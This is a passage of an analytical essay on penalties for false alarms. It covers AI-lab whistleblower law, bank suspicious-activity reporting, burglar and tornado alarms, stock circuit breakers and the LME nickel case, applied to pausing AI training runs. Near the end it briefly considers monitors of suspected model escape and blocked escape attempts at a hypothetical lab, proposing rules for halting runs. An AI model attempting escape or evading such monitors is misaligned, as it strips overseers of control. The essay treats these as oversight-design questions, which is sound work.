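Early drafts of California's SB 53 protected all employees, contractors and board members. San Francisco Public Press traces the law's narrower coverage to amendments in the first week of September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that if too many people had protection, the number who might use it unfairly would go "really high". He also mentioned the labs' fear of losing trade secrets.

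Limiting protection by job title is a poor way to prevent over-reporting, though the concern is reasonable. It denies protection to honest contractors who test models for dangerous abilities, even though labs often hire contractors for that work. The reasonable cause requirement already excludes most bad reports, whoever makes them. The law can protect trade secrets by limiting who may receive a report, as SB 53 does.

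The last row may matter most to the engineer. AI labs pay their staff partly in shares that vest over several years, so an employee who leaves early loses the rest. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year and has $1.2 million of shares still to vest. If she is out of work for five months, she loses $125,000 in salary and would receive $250,000 under the Senate bill. But the shares are worth almost ten times the lost salary. She might recover them by getting her job back or by persuading a court to count them as a loss, but none of these laws guarantees it. If she expected to lose both the salary and the shares and recover neither, a false alarm would cost her 53 months' pay, and her threshold for speaking up would be about 98%. A new employer might offer her shares, which would reduce her loss and lower the threshold somewhat.

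### What the labs promise

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, which put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. William Saunders, another former employee, told a Senate committee that people who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI backed down in 2024 after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about dangers that were not yet illegal.

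Besides its anonymous channel and its bar on retaliation, Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement clauses that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If it does offer a non-disparagement clause, staff must be free to disclose that the clause exists. The promise also covers job candidates and former employees, and it includes public statements, which most of the laws above leave out. But it limits only what Anthropic may put in a contract, so it doesn't stop the company from dismissing a current employee who gives an interview. An ordinary confidentiality agreement could still apply.

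OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement clauses in 2024. It also published a Raising Concerns Policy that bars retaliation and lists an anonymous hotline for employees.

A lab's own promises are most useful where the law protects workers least. A lab could promise tomorrow that nobody will lose unvested shares for raising a reasonable alarm, and it could include contractors. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and an employee may struggle to enforce a promise unless it is also in her contract.

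### In court

The clearest test so far is a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former engineering leader at xAI, filed against the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety measures he wanted for the chatbot Grok and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

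The firing took place before SB 53 took effect, when California's general whistleblower law protected only reports of illegal conduct. That is probably why Kim's lawyers present a warning about danger as a warning about illegality, arguing that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Sayidali and colleagues describe another dispute, over why OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026. She had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety only weeks before. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's rule on proof is meant for such disputes, but she might not have been able to use it, because the law's catastrophic risks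 don't include harm to children from a chatbot.

Neither dispute is about a false alarm. No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI lab employee reasonably feared a danger that did not exist.

### Reporting is not stopping

If Carrow dismissed the head of research over the nine days lost when she halted the run, she would have much less legal protection than the engineer who made the phone call. SB 53 protects "disclosing" information, and the EU Directive likewise covers reports. The Senate bill protects "providing information", including to a colleague with the authority to end the misconduct, but it doesn't protect that colleague for using the authority. None of the three expressly protects someone who orders a pause, a protection that offshore rig workers in the United States do have.

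The closest legal protection is a right to refuse. New York's law also protects people who object to a dangerous practice or won't take part in it, and California's general law protects people who refuse to do something illegal. An engineer in New York who declined to restart the paused run might have a case, but only for withholding her own work and not for stopping other people's.

The head of research could argue that Carrow really dismissed her for passing the warning to the chief executive. Carrow would reply that it had an independent reason, her bad decision. A judge would then have to decide which act led to the dismissal, even though she did both within a few minutes.

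The law may protect an engineer who calls her boss to report a concern, but it doesn't mention stopping a run. If she stops the run before she calls, the lab can say it punished her for stopping it rather than for the report. She is therefore legally safest if she leaves the run going until someone answers her call, which is a problem for labs that want to let engineers halt runs themselves.

A lab could protect employees who raise a false alarm without waiting for Congress, by writing into its employment contracts that nobody will lose pay, shares or a job for ordering a pause because they reasonably believed there was danger. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly addresses the problem, but the company has not published such a guarantee.

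## What happens when raising an alarm costs nothing?

If Carrow promised never to penalise a false alarm, the engineer's f would fall to zero, and so would her stopping threshold, f/(f + m). Any penalty for silence would then give her a reason to report everything she noticed. American banks have reported suspicious transactions on nearly those terms since 1996, and they are the best-documented case of over-reporting. In over-reporting, the number of weak alarms makes the serious ones harder to find or believe.

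### Why banks report so much

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose (*Better Information Needed on Effectiveness of Federal Efforts*, a 2024 report by GAO, Congress's auditor). The bank sends the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database police and prosecutors can search.

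Companies that fail to report suspicious activity can face large fines. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists only three penalties that year, against TD Bank, a casino and the cash-transport company Brink's, but they totaled more than $1.3 billion. A bank that reports an innocent customer pays no fine, and the law protects it if the customer sues. One bank falsely reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

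The number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. All kinds of institutions together, including casinos and money-transfer businesses, filed 4.3 million reports in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, was already warning in 2005 that banks seemed to think they could stay out of trouble by filing more, whether or not anything looked suspicious, a practice officials call defensive filing.

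### How higher fines can make reports useless

Előd Takáts built the first formal model of the problem in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006; journal version 2011). In the model, a bank can pay to check a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction involves money laundering. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government can't see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed. If investigators prove laundering in a transaction the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine.

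Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, 200 of which are laundering, and its checks are right 90% of the time.

| | Laundering | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looks suspicious** | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| **Looks ordinary** | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |

If the bank reports only the suspicious-looking payments, about 16% of its reports involve real laundering. If it reports everything, the share falls to 2%, which is what investigators would find by picking payments at random.

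The bank's choice depends on the ordinary-looking payments, each of which has a 1 in 442 chance of being laundering. Suppose investigators would uncover 5% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report, the fine is $500,000, and a report costs $100 to file. The expected fine for not reporting one of these payments is then $57, which is less than the cost of a report, so the bank doesn't report it. If the government doubles the fine to $1 million, the expected fine rises to $113, and the bank reports all 10,000 payments.

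A very low fine fails too, because if checking a payment costs $20, the bank won't check unless the fine is at least about $35,000.

| Fine | What the bank does | Share of reports that are about laundering |
|---|---|---|
| **Below about $35,000** | Checks nothing and reports nothing | No reports |
| **About $35,000 to $884,000** | Reports what looks suspicious | 16% |
| **Above about $884,000** | Reports everything | 2% |

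In the model, the government prosecutes as much money laundering when banks report everything as when they report nothing, because it learns equally little in both cases. Society is worse off when banks report everything, because someone has to pay to file and check the reports.

Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Governments investigate more harmful crimes harder, so a bank that doesn't report laundering is more likely to be caught. In the example, raising the detection rate from 5% to 10% has the same effect on the bank as doubling the fine. A government that raises both the detection rate and the fine, as the United States did after the attacks of September 11, 2001, may get many more reports but learn less from them.

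The two remedies are a lower fine and a reporting fee. If the bank had to pay a $50 fee on top of the $100 each report already costs it, it would not report ordinary-looking payments even with a $1 million fine, because the $150 total is more than the $113 expected fine for not reporting one. It would still report suspicious-looking payments, because the expected fine for not reporting one is nearly $7,800. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, since they would still make each extra report more expensive for the bank that files it.

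### Do investigators use the reports?

Takáts found that federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined while reports kept rising. That fits the model, but other things changed too, including how investigators divided their time after 2001. His argument also assumes that the amount of money criminals launder stayed steady, and estimates of that amount are very rough. GAO's data show 1,204 guilty outcomes for defendants charged under money-laundering statutes in fiscal 2018 and 971 in fiscal 2022, but this drop is also hard to interpret because the pandemic disrupted the courts in between.

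The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, surveyed 19 large banks for its report *Getting to Effectiveness*. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of those reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Critics quote this figure more than any other, but investigators probably use a larger share of the reports, because they can read them in the database without contacting the bank.

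Official figures give a much better impression. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN counted almost 64 million searches of its data, which include other kinds of report besides suspicious activity reports. Of the cases that the tax agency's criminal investigators opened that year, 88.6% had at least one report of some kind on the main suspect. But only about one case in ten began with a suspicious activity report. Investigators seem to use the database mostly to look up people they already suspect.

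An archive of reports can be useful even when most of them go unread. Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not, a rule close to the one in the bottom row of the table. In fiscal 2023, agencies opened fewer than 3% of the 167 million cash reports filed since 2014, according to GAO. Yet an estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought that raising the $10,000 limit would make it harder to fight crime.

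The weakest point in applying Takáts's model to real banks is its assumption that a report conveys only a yes or a no. Real reports contain names, accounts and a written explanation, and a computer can search millions of them. An extra report does little harm to an investigator who searches for a suspect's name, but it wastes the time of one who has to read whatever came in overnight. "If everything is important, then nothing is important," said one federal investigator who does this triage, in Mondaq's *SAR quality over quantity*.

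Pressure on banks to report suspicious transactions doesn't always produce only low-quality reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The banks may have stopped short of reporting everything because an inspector can look at how a bank reaches its decisions, whereas a fine for a missed case punishes only the outcome.

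It is well established that banks file many reports of little value, but much less certain that the extra reports let more launderers escape. American data can't settle whether they do. GAO found that FinCEN's surveys of its users between 2018 and 2022 had response rates of 2% to 10%, and that no complete government-wide figures exist on the results of investigations.

The US government has nevertheless decided that there are too many reports. John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, complained that useless ones often overwhelm law enforcement, according to Orrick's *Treasury’s Hurley favors a less burdensome, outcome-based compliance process* (2025). Under a rule proposed in April 2026, a bank with a properly designed programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out (FinCEN, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar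 change in July. In late October, Haque's *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (2026) described a continuing debate over whether the overhaul would make supervision smarter or just weaker. These proposals would reduce the penalty for not reporting, as Takáts recommended, without adding a fee for reports.

Raising the dollar threshold for suspicious activity reports would be simpler, but it would exclude cases involving small sums, however strong the suspicion. According to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO, doubling the threshold would have cut the number of reports by 21% in 2018.

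### Charging for false burglar alarms

Cities have tried something much closer to a reporting fee with burglar alarms. These alarms call for police whenever a sensor trips, usually because of a pet, a loose door or an employee who has forgotten the code. Rana Sampson's *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide published by the US Justice Department, estimates that 94% to 98% of such calls are false. Without a fee, the owner pays nothing for the police visit, while the city pays for the officers and someone else may wait longer for help.

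Many cities now allow an alarm owner a few false alarms a year without charge, then bill for each further one, often at a rising rate. The owner can avoid the bill by moving a sensor or training the staff. Some cities go further and send police only after a guard, a camera or a witness has confirmed a problem. After Salt Lake City introduced this rule in December 2000, its officers attended about 90% fewer alarm calls.

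The effect on burglary is less clear. Supporters of verification say burglars did not take advantage of it, while alarm companies argue that it leaves their customers exposed. Burglary rates vary for many reasons, so comparing one city before and after the change can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Part of the saving was also a cost shifted to alarm companies, which had to send their own guards to check.

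Verification rules of this kind generally exempt panic and robbery alarms, which a person sets off by pressing a button, so police still respond to those at once. People press panic buttons by mistake too, but a shopkeeper held at gunpoint can't wait for a guard to confirm the robbery, and city officials don't want her to hesitate over a fee.

### When people stop believing warnings

A false burglar alarm mostly wastes police time, but a false public warning can do more damage if people learn to ignore later warnings. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area.

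Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States and found more casualties where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, after allowing for differences such as the strength of the storm. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between one area and another, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. But the casualty records don't show whether the victims had heard the warning and ignored it.

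Later researchers asked people directly, with mixed results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other precautions, even though they had little idea how often their local warnings were false. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found no link between a county's actual false alarm rate and what people did. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

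Surveys rely on what people remember or expect to do, so the casualty records deserve more weight on whether false alarms lead to deaths. Still, if residents don't notice the false alarm rate, it is hard to see how that rate would make them complacent, and some unmeasured difference between counties may explain part of the result. False alarms could plausibly reduce trust and possibly lead to deaths, but the loss of trust isn't automatic and varies from place to place.

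If forecasters were fined for each false warning, they would wait for more certainty, and some towns would get their warning too late.

### Who can adjust the detector?

A fee for false alarms works well when the person who pays it can make the alarm more accurate. A bank can retrain its software, and a shop can fix its door. Each has many alarms to learn from and can treat the fee as a small, predictable business expense. The bank also faces a large fine if it reports too little, and the shop wants police to come when there is a burglar, so a modest fee won't stop either from raising alarms.

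The engineer at Carrow has no detector to adjust. She saw something odd once, late at night, and had to decide whether to mention it. She might not see anything like it again for years, so a penalty would mostly teach her to keep quiet next time. Even if she were promised that she wouldn't be punished, she would still face informal penalties for raising an alarm. Airlines that rarely reprimand pilots for going around have not had a large number of unnecessary go-arounds.

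A lab can still punish people who invent dangers. The case for a fee does apply to automatic monitors, which are detectors like burglar alarms. A lab could charge the budget of the team that runs the monitor for the time staff spend on false alerts, as long as it also counted missed dangers against that team.

A lab that receives many weak alarms from its staff can sort them by severity before it halts anything. Banks already do this on a huge scale. Those in the 2017 survey reviewed about 25 alerts for every report they filed. Suppose Carrow's staff raise 300 concerns a month and its investigators can look closely at 30. The investigators could rank each concern using the written note that helps show the engineer's belief was reasonable, if she also states how bad the danger could be. A 1% chance of a $2 billion escape, with an expected loss of $20 million, would then go ahead of an even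 chance of a $1 million fault. This also avoids the problem in Takáts's model, because a reviewer who reads "one in a hundred" learns far more than one who receives a bare alarm, and can ring the engineer to ask why. A suspected escape should skip the queue, as a panic alarm does, and lead to an immediate short pause. The other concerns can wait, and the people who raised them should pay nothing, even if their concerns are among the 270 that nobody investigates closely.

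## What do trading halts show about who should pay?

Stock exchanges already use the kind of immediate short pause that a lab could order for a suspected escape. Under a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule the exchanges published long in advance, all trading stops if share prices across the market fall too far in one day. No individual decides to stop the market, so nobody takes the blame if a halt proves unnecessary, and traders bear their own losses. Things went much less smoothly in March 2022, when the head of the London Metal Exchange had to judge for himself whether the nickel market had become dangerous.

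### Fifteen minutes at 7%

American exchanges compare the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, with its level at the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| **7%** | Trading stops for 15 minutes, but only if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| **13%** | The same again |
| **20%** | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

These thresholds date from 2012, but the index did not reach any of them until the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when it fell by 7% on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. On the 16th, it did so within about a second of the opening. The US stock market regulator, the SEC, reviewed the four halts in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the rule permanent. Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped promptly each time, and every company in the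 index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt.

Suppose an investor owned shares worth $100,000 at the previous close and wanted to sell when they were down 7%. If trading halted before she could sell, and the shares were down 9% when she did, she lost another $2,000. Nobody repaid her, and the buyer got the shares for $2,000 less. The exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts began, but otherwise let gains and losses stand.

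It is hard to tell whether the halts did any good. The exchanges' own study, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), concluded that they had calmed the market, but the SEC called the evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came so early in the day that there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with, and prices normally swing less as the morning goes on. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a release from the industry's trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that selling pressure eased after the halts. The index still fell further after the halt on all four days, and on March 16 it was at one point down more than 12%. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT Sloan, asked in an article by the school whether such frequent pauses were necessary during "a major fundamental shock".

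The SEC found that the halts had caused no apparent harm, which makes it easier to leave the losses with traders. If a false alarm does little more than delay people by 15 minutes, a compensation scheme would hardly be worth setting up.

### A false alarm that nobody had to answer for

The clearest false alarms came earlier, in 1997. The first American circuit breaker, adopted in 1988 after the crash of October 1987, stopped trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points and again at 400, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. Share prices rose so much that by 1996 a 250-point fall was only about 4.5%. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, but on October 27, 1997, the index passed both, with a total fall of about 7%. The industry afterwards decided that falls of that size had not justified stopping trading.

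The exchanges replaced the points with percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, the market fell 9% and rebounded without triggering a halt. Regulators worried that another such plunge could damage confidence in the market, and in 2012 the first threshold came down to 7%. The rule had produced false alarms and then, arguably, failed to halt trading when it should have. Both times the exchanges and the SEC changed the threshold, and no employee had to defend a decision to halt trading or let it continue.

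They also shortened the halts. The two stages lasted one hour and two hours in 1988, and each has lasted 15 minutes since 2012. The exchanges must now take part in regular tests, report to the SEC within six months of any halt, and review the rule whenever the market falls by 5%.

South Korea has halted trading far more often lately. Its rule stops trading for 20 minutes after falls of 8% and 15%, and closes the market for the day at 20%. After each of the shorter halts, the exchange collects orders for ten minutes and fills them all at one price, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) implies that the main index had triggered only six halts before 2026. By July 29, when investors sold chipmakers' shares over doubts about AI spending, the index had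 triggered at least eight in 2026, going by the count in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

These halts did not reliably stop the selling. Financial News (2026) reports that after a halt on July 7, the index closed down 4.9% and lost another 5.4% on the next trading day. Brokers attributed the turmoil to borrowed money and to funds that multiply the daily moves of a single share. If they are right, the halt could not fix the underlying problem.

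### When the safeguard pulls the market down

China's experience was worse. At the start of 2016 it introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market reached both thresholds on January 4 and again on January 7, and the authorities withdrew the rule within a week of its first use. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts added to volatility and made prices slower to reflect what investors knew.

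One explanation is that traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it, and so bring it about. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how it can arise even when every investor behaves sensibly. In the model, the more optimistic investors borrow to buy extra shares. If prices drop while the market is open, they can sell shares to repay what they owe. They can't do this during a halt, and a further fall might ruin them. So they have to repay their debts before trading stops by selling to the pessimists at a price the pessimists will pay.

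Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A share closed at $100 yesterday, and trading will stop if it falls to $93. After bad news, the optimists think the share is worth $97 and the pessimists $90. As long as the optimists can borrow freely, the price settles at around $95 and there is no halt. But if they fear a halt and sell, the only buyers left are pessimists. The price then drops towards $90 and trading stops at $93, although the news alone would not have caused a halt.

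In the model, prices swing more sharply as they near the threshold, which makes a halt even more likely. Chen and colleagues also found that a circuit breaker tends to leave investors better off overall if they trade mostly on mistaken beliefs, and worse off if they trade mostly to share risk.

Several pieces of evidence support the idea. Chen and colleagues report that market data fit their predictions. Selling in China increased as the market approached the 7% threshold, which led a committee advising the SEC to recommend in 2016 that the first American threshold be 10%. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied stocks that also had their own price limits. On one measure, the pull of a stock's upper limit grew six-fold when the market came within 3% of a halt, though only a small group of stocks reached that limit during the collapse.

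The American exchanges found no magnet effect in March 2020. On March 11 the index fell by 6.07%, then rose again before reaching the 7% threshold. On three of the four days with halts, it kept falling afterwards but bottomed out less than 10% down. On the fourth, March 16, it stopped less than a percentage point short of the 13% threshold. This is some evidence against a magnet effect at 13%. The evidence is weaker for 7%, because three of the halts came before traders had much time to rush to sell.

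China's thresholds were also much closer together. After a first halt at 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who needed to sell had good reason to do so as soon as trading resumed. In the United States, the first halt came at 7%, and prices had to fall another six points to trigger a second short halt. The danger therefore seems to depend on the design of the rule. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a second theoretical study, also finds a magnet effect, and proposes triggering halts by how much prices are swinging instead of how far they have fallen, which makes the effect milder.

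### Nickel at $100,000 a tonne

The London Metal Exchange had no fixed threshold for closing its nickel market. In early March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, nickel for delivery in three months cost less than $30,000 a tonne. On Monday, March 7, it rose by 69% to close at $48,078. The largest one-day move in the previous 20 years had been about a fifth of that size. The exchange's senior managers discussed suspending trading that day but decided to wait.

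| London time, March 8 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **1:00 a.m.** | Electronic trading opened, with the price near $50,000 |
| **4:49 a.m.** | At $60,000, junior staff in Hong Kong switched off the automatic price limits |
| **6:08 a.m.** | The price peaked at $101,365 |
| **8:15 a.m.** | The exchange suspended trading |
| **12:05 p.m.** | The exchange cancelled every trade made since midnight |

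The danger came from the deposits that members had to make with the clearing house. The clearing house, which belongs to the same group as the exchange, stands between every buyer and seller and guarantees that both get what they agreed. To protect itself, it makes members deposit more money, known as margin, when prices move against them. A member who had agreed to deliver 100 tonnes at $48,000 a tonne and didn't yet own the metal would have been $3.2 million worse off with the price at $80,000, and would have had to cover that loss within hours.

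At 7:24 a.m. the clearing house's head of market risk circulated a calculation showing that members across the whole market would owe another $19.75 billion by 9 a.m. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) records that the exchange expected at least five members to default and thought at least four more might. In what one executive called a "death spiral", the clearing house would then have to buy nickel to meet the defaulters' obligations, pushing the price up again and bankrupting others.

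Matthew Chamberlain, the exchange's chief executive, had woken at about 5:30 and concluded within 20 minutes that no news could explain the price. He thought the market had become "disorderly", a word that neither the law nor the exchange's rules defined. After suspending trading, he and at least 24 colleagues spent 52 minutes considering what to do about the morning's trades. They could let the trades stand and demand the $19.75 billion in margin, or let them stand but calculate margin from Monday's closing price, which would have required only $570 million. They could also change the prices, but that would have imposed deals that nobody had agreed to. Chamberlain chose to cancel the trades.

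Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024), from the barristers who represented the exchange, puts the cancelled trades at $12 billion. The hedge fund Elliott said it had lost about $456 million in profit. Jane Street, a trading firm, put its loss at about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. The buyers on the other side of these trades gained, at least on paper, because they no longer had to pay up to $100,000 a tonne. Unlike a halt at 7%, a cancellation takes a profit from one identifiable trader and relieves another of a debt, and the loser is likely to sue.

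### Why the English courts sided with the exchange

Elliott objected to the cancellation and to the way Chamberlain had decided that the market was disorderly, but did not challenge the suspension in its own right. Chamberlain had not investigated why the price was rising, asked Elliott for its views or worked out when the disorder began.

The Court of Appeal rejected all of this, as the High Court had done in 2023. It held that Chamberlain didn't need to know the cause of the extreme price, because he had no rational explanation for it and very little time. Investigators later found that the cause was a "short squeeze", in which traders who had promised to sell nickel, including the Chinese producer Tsingshan, had to buy at almost any price. In the court's view, knowing this would only have confirmed that the market was disorderly. Elliott also couldn't point to anything it might have said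 that would have changed the decision.

The court also accepted that the cheaper option was not really available. If the trades had stood, the clearing house would have guaranteed deals at up to $100,000 a tonne with deposits based on a price of $48,000 a tonne.

Elliott's human rights claim that the exchange had taken its property failed because Elliott had traded under rules that allowed the exchange to cancel trades in exceptional circumstances. The law required the exchange to have that power, and Elliott's profit had therefore depended on the exchange not using it. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025, and three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review* page.

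The cancellation made it impossible to know whether the defaults would have happened. The court had to decide only whether the exchange's fears were reasonable. The regulator later investigated and concluded that margin calls at the morning's prices would probably have led to several defaults, which supports those fears.

The decision did harm beyond the lost profits. Tobin and Desai (2023), in *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*, quote Elliott's complaint about "an absence of trade certainty". Traders who can't be sure that a completed deal will stand may trade elsewhere or demand a better price for the risk.

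### A fine for being unprepared

The exchange did eventually pay, but for weak controls before the stop. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's market regulator, fined it £9,245,900 (*Final Notice*, 2025). It was the FCA's first fine of this kind against a British exchange.

The exchange's price bands automatically rejected trades too far from the current price. Its staff had learned to treat the bands as protection against typing errors and faulty software. If a trader confirmed that a very high price was intentional, the staff saw it as their job to let the trade through. On the night of March 8, the small team in Hong Kong kept widening the nickel bands as the price rose, and then switched them off.

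Nobody on the night team called London as the price rose. Managers had gone home knowing that a further rise could bankrupt some members, but had not told the team to call them if that happened. The team's routine emails about the price went to mailboxes that nobody read overnight. Staff who had no power to suspend the market were therefore able to remove its only automatic protection, and the executives handling the crisis did not find out until about a day later.

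Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange* reports that the exchange accepts that flaws in its systems let the price rise faster. An earlier stop would also have left fewer trades to cancel. Elliott traded between 4:23 and 8:07 a.m., so a suspension at 4:49 would have limited the dispute to its trades from the first 26 minutes.

The fine did not compensate Elliott, which received none of it, and it was less than 3% of what Elliott said it had lost. It did at least give the exchange an incentive in the right direction, because it penalized the exchange for not being ready to stop trading sooner, rather than for stopping.

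### What legal immunity buys

Elliott might have received nothing even if it had shown that the exchange acted unlawfully. British law exempts exchanges from damages for what they do as regulators, unless they act in bad faith or breach someone's human rights.

American exchanges have even stronger protection. Congress and the SEC rely on them to police their own markets, and exchanges have the same absolute immunity as judges and prosecutors when they do so (Flumenbaum and Karp, 2018). When an exchange suspended a company's shares on the first day of a public offering, a federal appeals court held that the company could not sue for damages. Another appeals court, the Second Circuit, ruled in *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq Stock Market, Inc.* (2005) that the immunity applies even to claims of fraud.

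Immunity lets an exchange halt trading sooner. Suppose an unnecessary halt costs the exchange $1 million in lost fees and costs traders $49 million, while failing to halt when the danger is real costs $1 billion, of which the exchange bears $15 million. Under the formula f/(f + m), an exchange that had to compensate traders for unnecessary halts would halt only when the chance of real danger was above 50/65, or about 77%. With immunity, its threshold would be 1/16, or about 6%, close to the 5% that would minimize total expected losses.

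The same immunity makes the exchange less careful. A $2 million system that prevented one unnecessary halt would save traders $49 million but the exchange only $1 million, so the exchange would have no financial reason to buy it. Immunity can also protect an exchange that fails to act, in which case it lowers m as well as f.

Courts have limited exchanges' immunity by asking what kind of act caused the loss. According to Foley & Lardner's *Stock Exchange Immunity Erodes as Biz Models Evolve* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit refused Nasdaq immunity over claims that it had promoted WorldCom shares to increase trading, because that served only its own business. The court also put the burden of proof on whoever claims immunity. Ho (2018) reports that in 2017 another court refused immunity to exchanges that had sold faster data to high-speed traders. The SEC has also argued that exchanges do not have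 absolute immunity, according to Law360's *No Absolute Immunity For Exchanges, SEC Tells 2nd Circ*. *Immunocompromised* (2014), a law review article, proposes denying immunity whenever an exchange acted mainly for business reasons.

The most useful distinction comes from a ruling on Facebook's troubled stock market launch in 2012. Steptoe's *Judge Sweet Dismisses Some But Not All Claims Against NASDAQ* reports that the ruling protected Nasdaq from claims over what it did during and after the launch, but not over how it had designed, tested and advertised its software beforehand. Nasdaq later agreed to pay investors $26.5 million. The British fine reflected a similar distinction. In both countries, each exchange paid for poor preparation but was largely safe from claims over decisions made during a crisis.

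That would also be a good division for an AI lab. Carrow's head of research had minutes to decide whether to halt the run, and penalizing her would make the next decision slower. The lab had months to label its servers correctly, and that work wasn't urgent.

Labs already get much of the exchanges' protection through contracts that leave customers to bear the cost of a mistaken pause, but they are under far less supervision. If lawmakers gave labs immunity for safety pauses, they would also have to stop companies from using safety as a pretext for withdrawing unprofitable models.

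### What an AI lab could copy

A lab could set a rule that certain events always stop a run. If Carrow had required training to halt for 30 minutes after any request to an unlisted address, the engineer would not have had to persuade anyone or defend her judgement later. When the address turned out to be harmless, her colleagues could have discussed whether the rule was too sensitive.

The exchanges' mistakes suggest how to write such a rule. A trigger based on the rate of alerts would work better than one based on a count as a lab grows. A trigger of 100 alerts a day may be sensible for a lab that runs a million tasks, but if the lab grows to 10 million, the same trigger will stop everything at a tenth of the original alert rate. The 250-point threshold became too sensitive in much the same way when share prices rose. Staff may also change their behaviour near a known threshold. If a third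 alert in a week meant a long shutdown, a team that had already had two might hurry through its riskiest work or find reasons not to report the next one. The first stage should therefore be short enough that staff don't do such things to avoid it.

The restart needs as much planning as the stop. American exchanges had every share trading again within 30 minutes of the end of each halt in March 2020. The nickel market stayed shut for eight days while managers worked out how to reopen it. A lab could list beforehand which logs to check, who must check them and who may then restart the run. Such a list might have cut Carrow's pause from nine days to half an hour.

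### What has no equivalent in a lab

Share prices are public, so anyone can check that the S&P 500 has fallen 7%, and when trading resumes, thousands of people with money at stake set a new price within minutes. There is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. OpenAI needed several days of tests just to decide that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. A lab can count events it observes directly, such as blocked escape attempts, but those records are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the lab reached its own threshold and carried on, or stopped for some other reason.

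Many decisions about AI will therefore resemble the nickel case more than the halts of 2020. Someone will have to decide with partial evidence and no agreed number to settle the question, and the people who lose money will argue that the decision was wrong. A published rule can still cover the clearest cases, which leaves fewer decisions for a person to defend.

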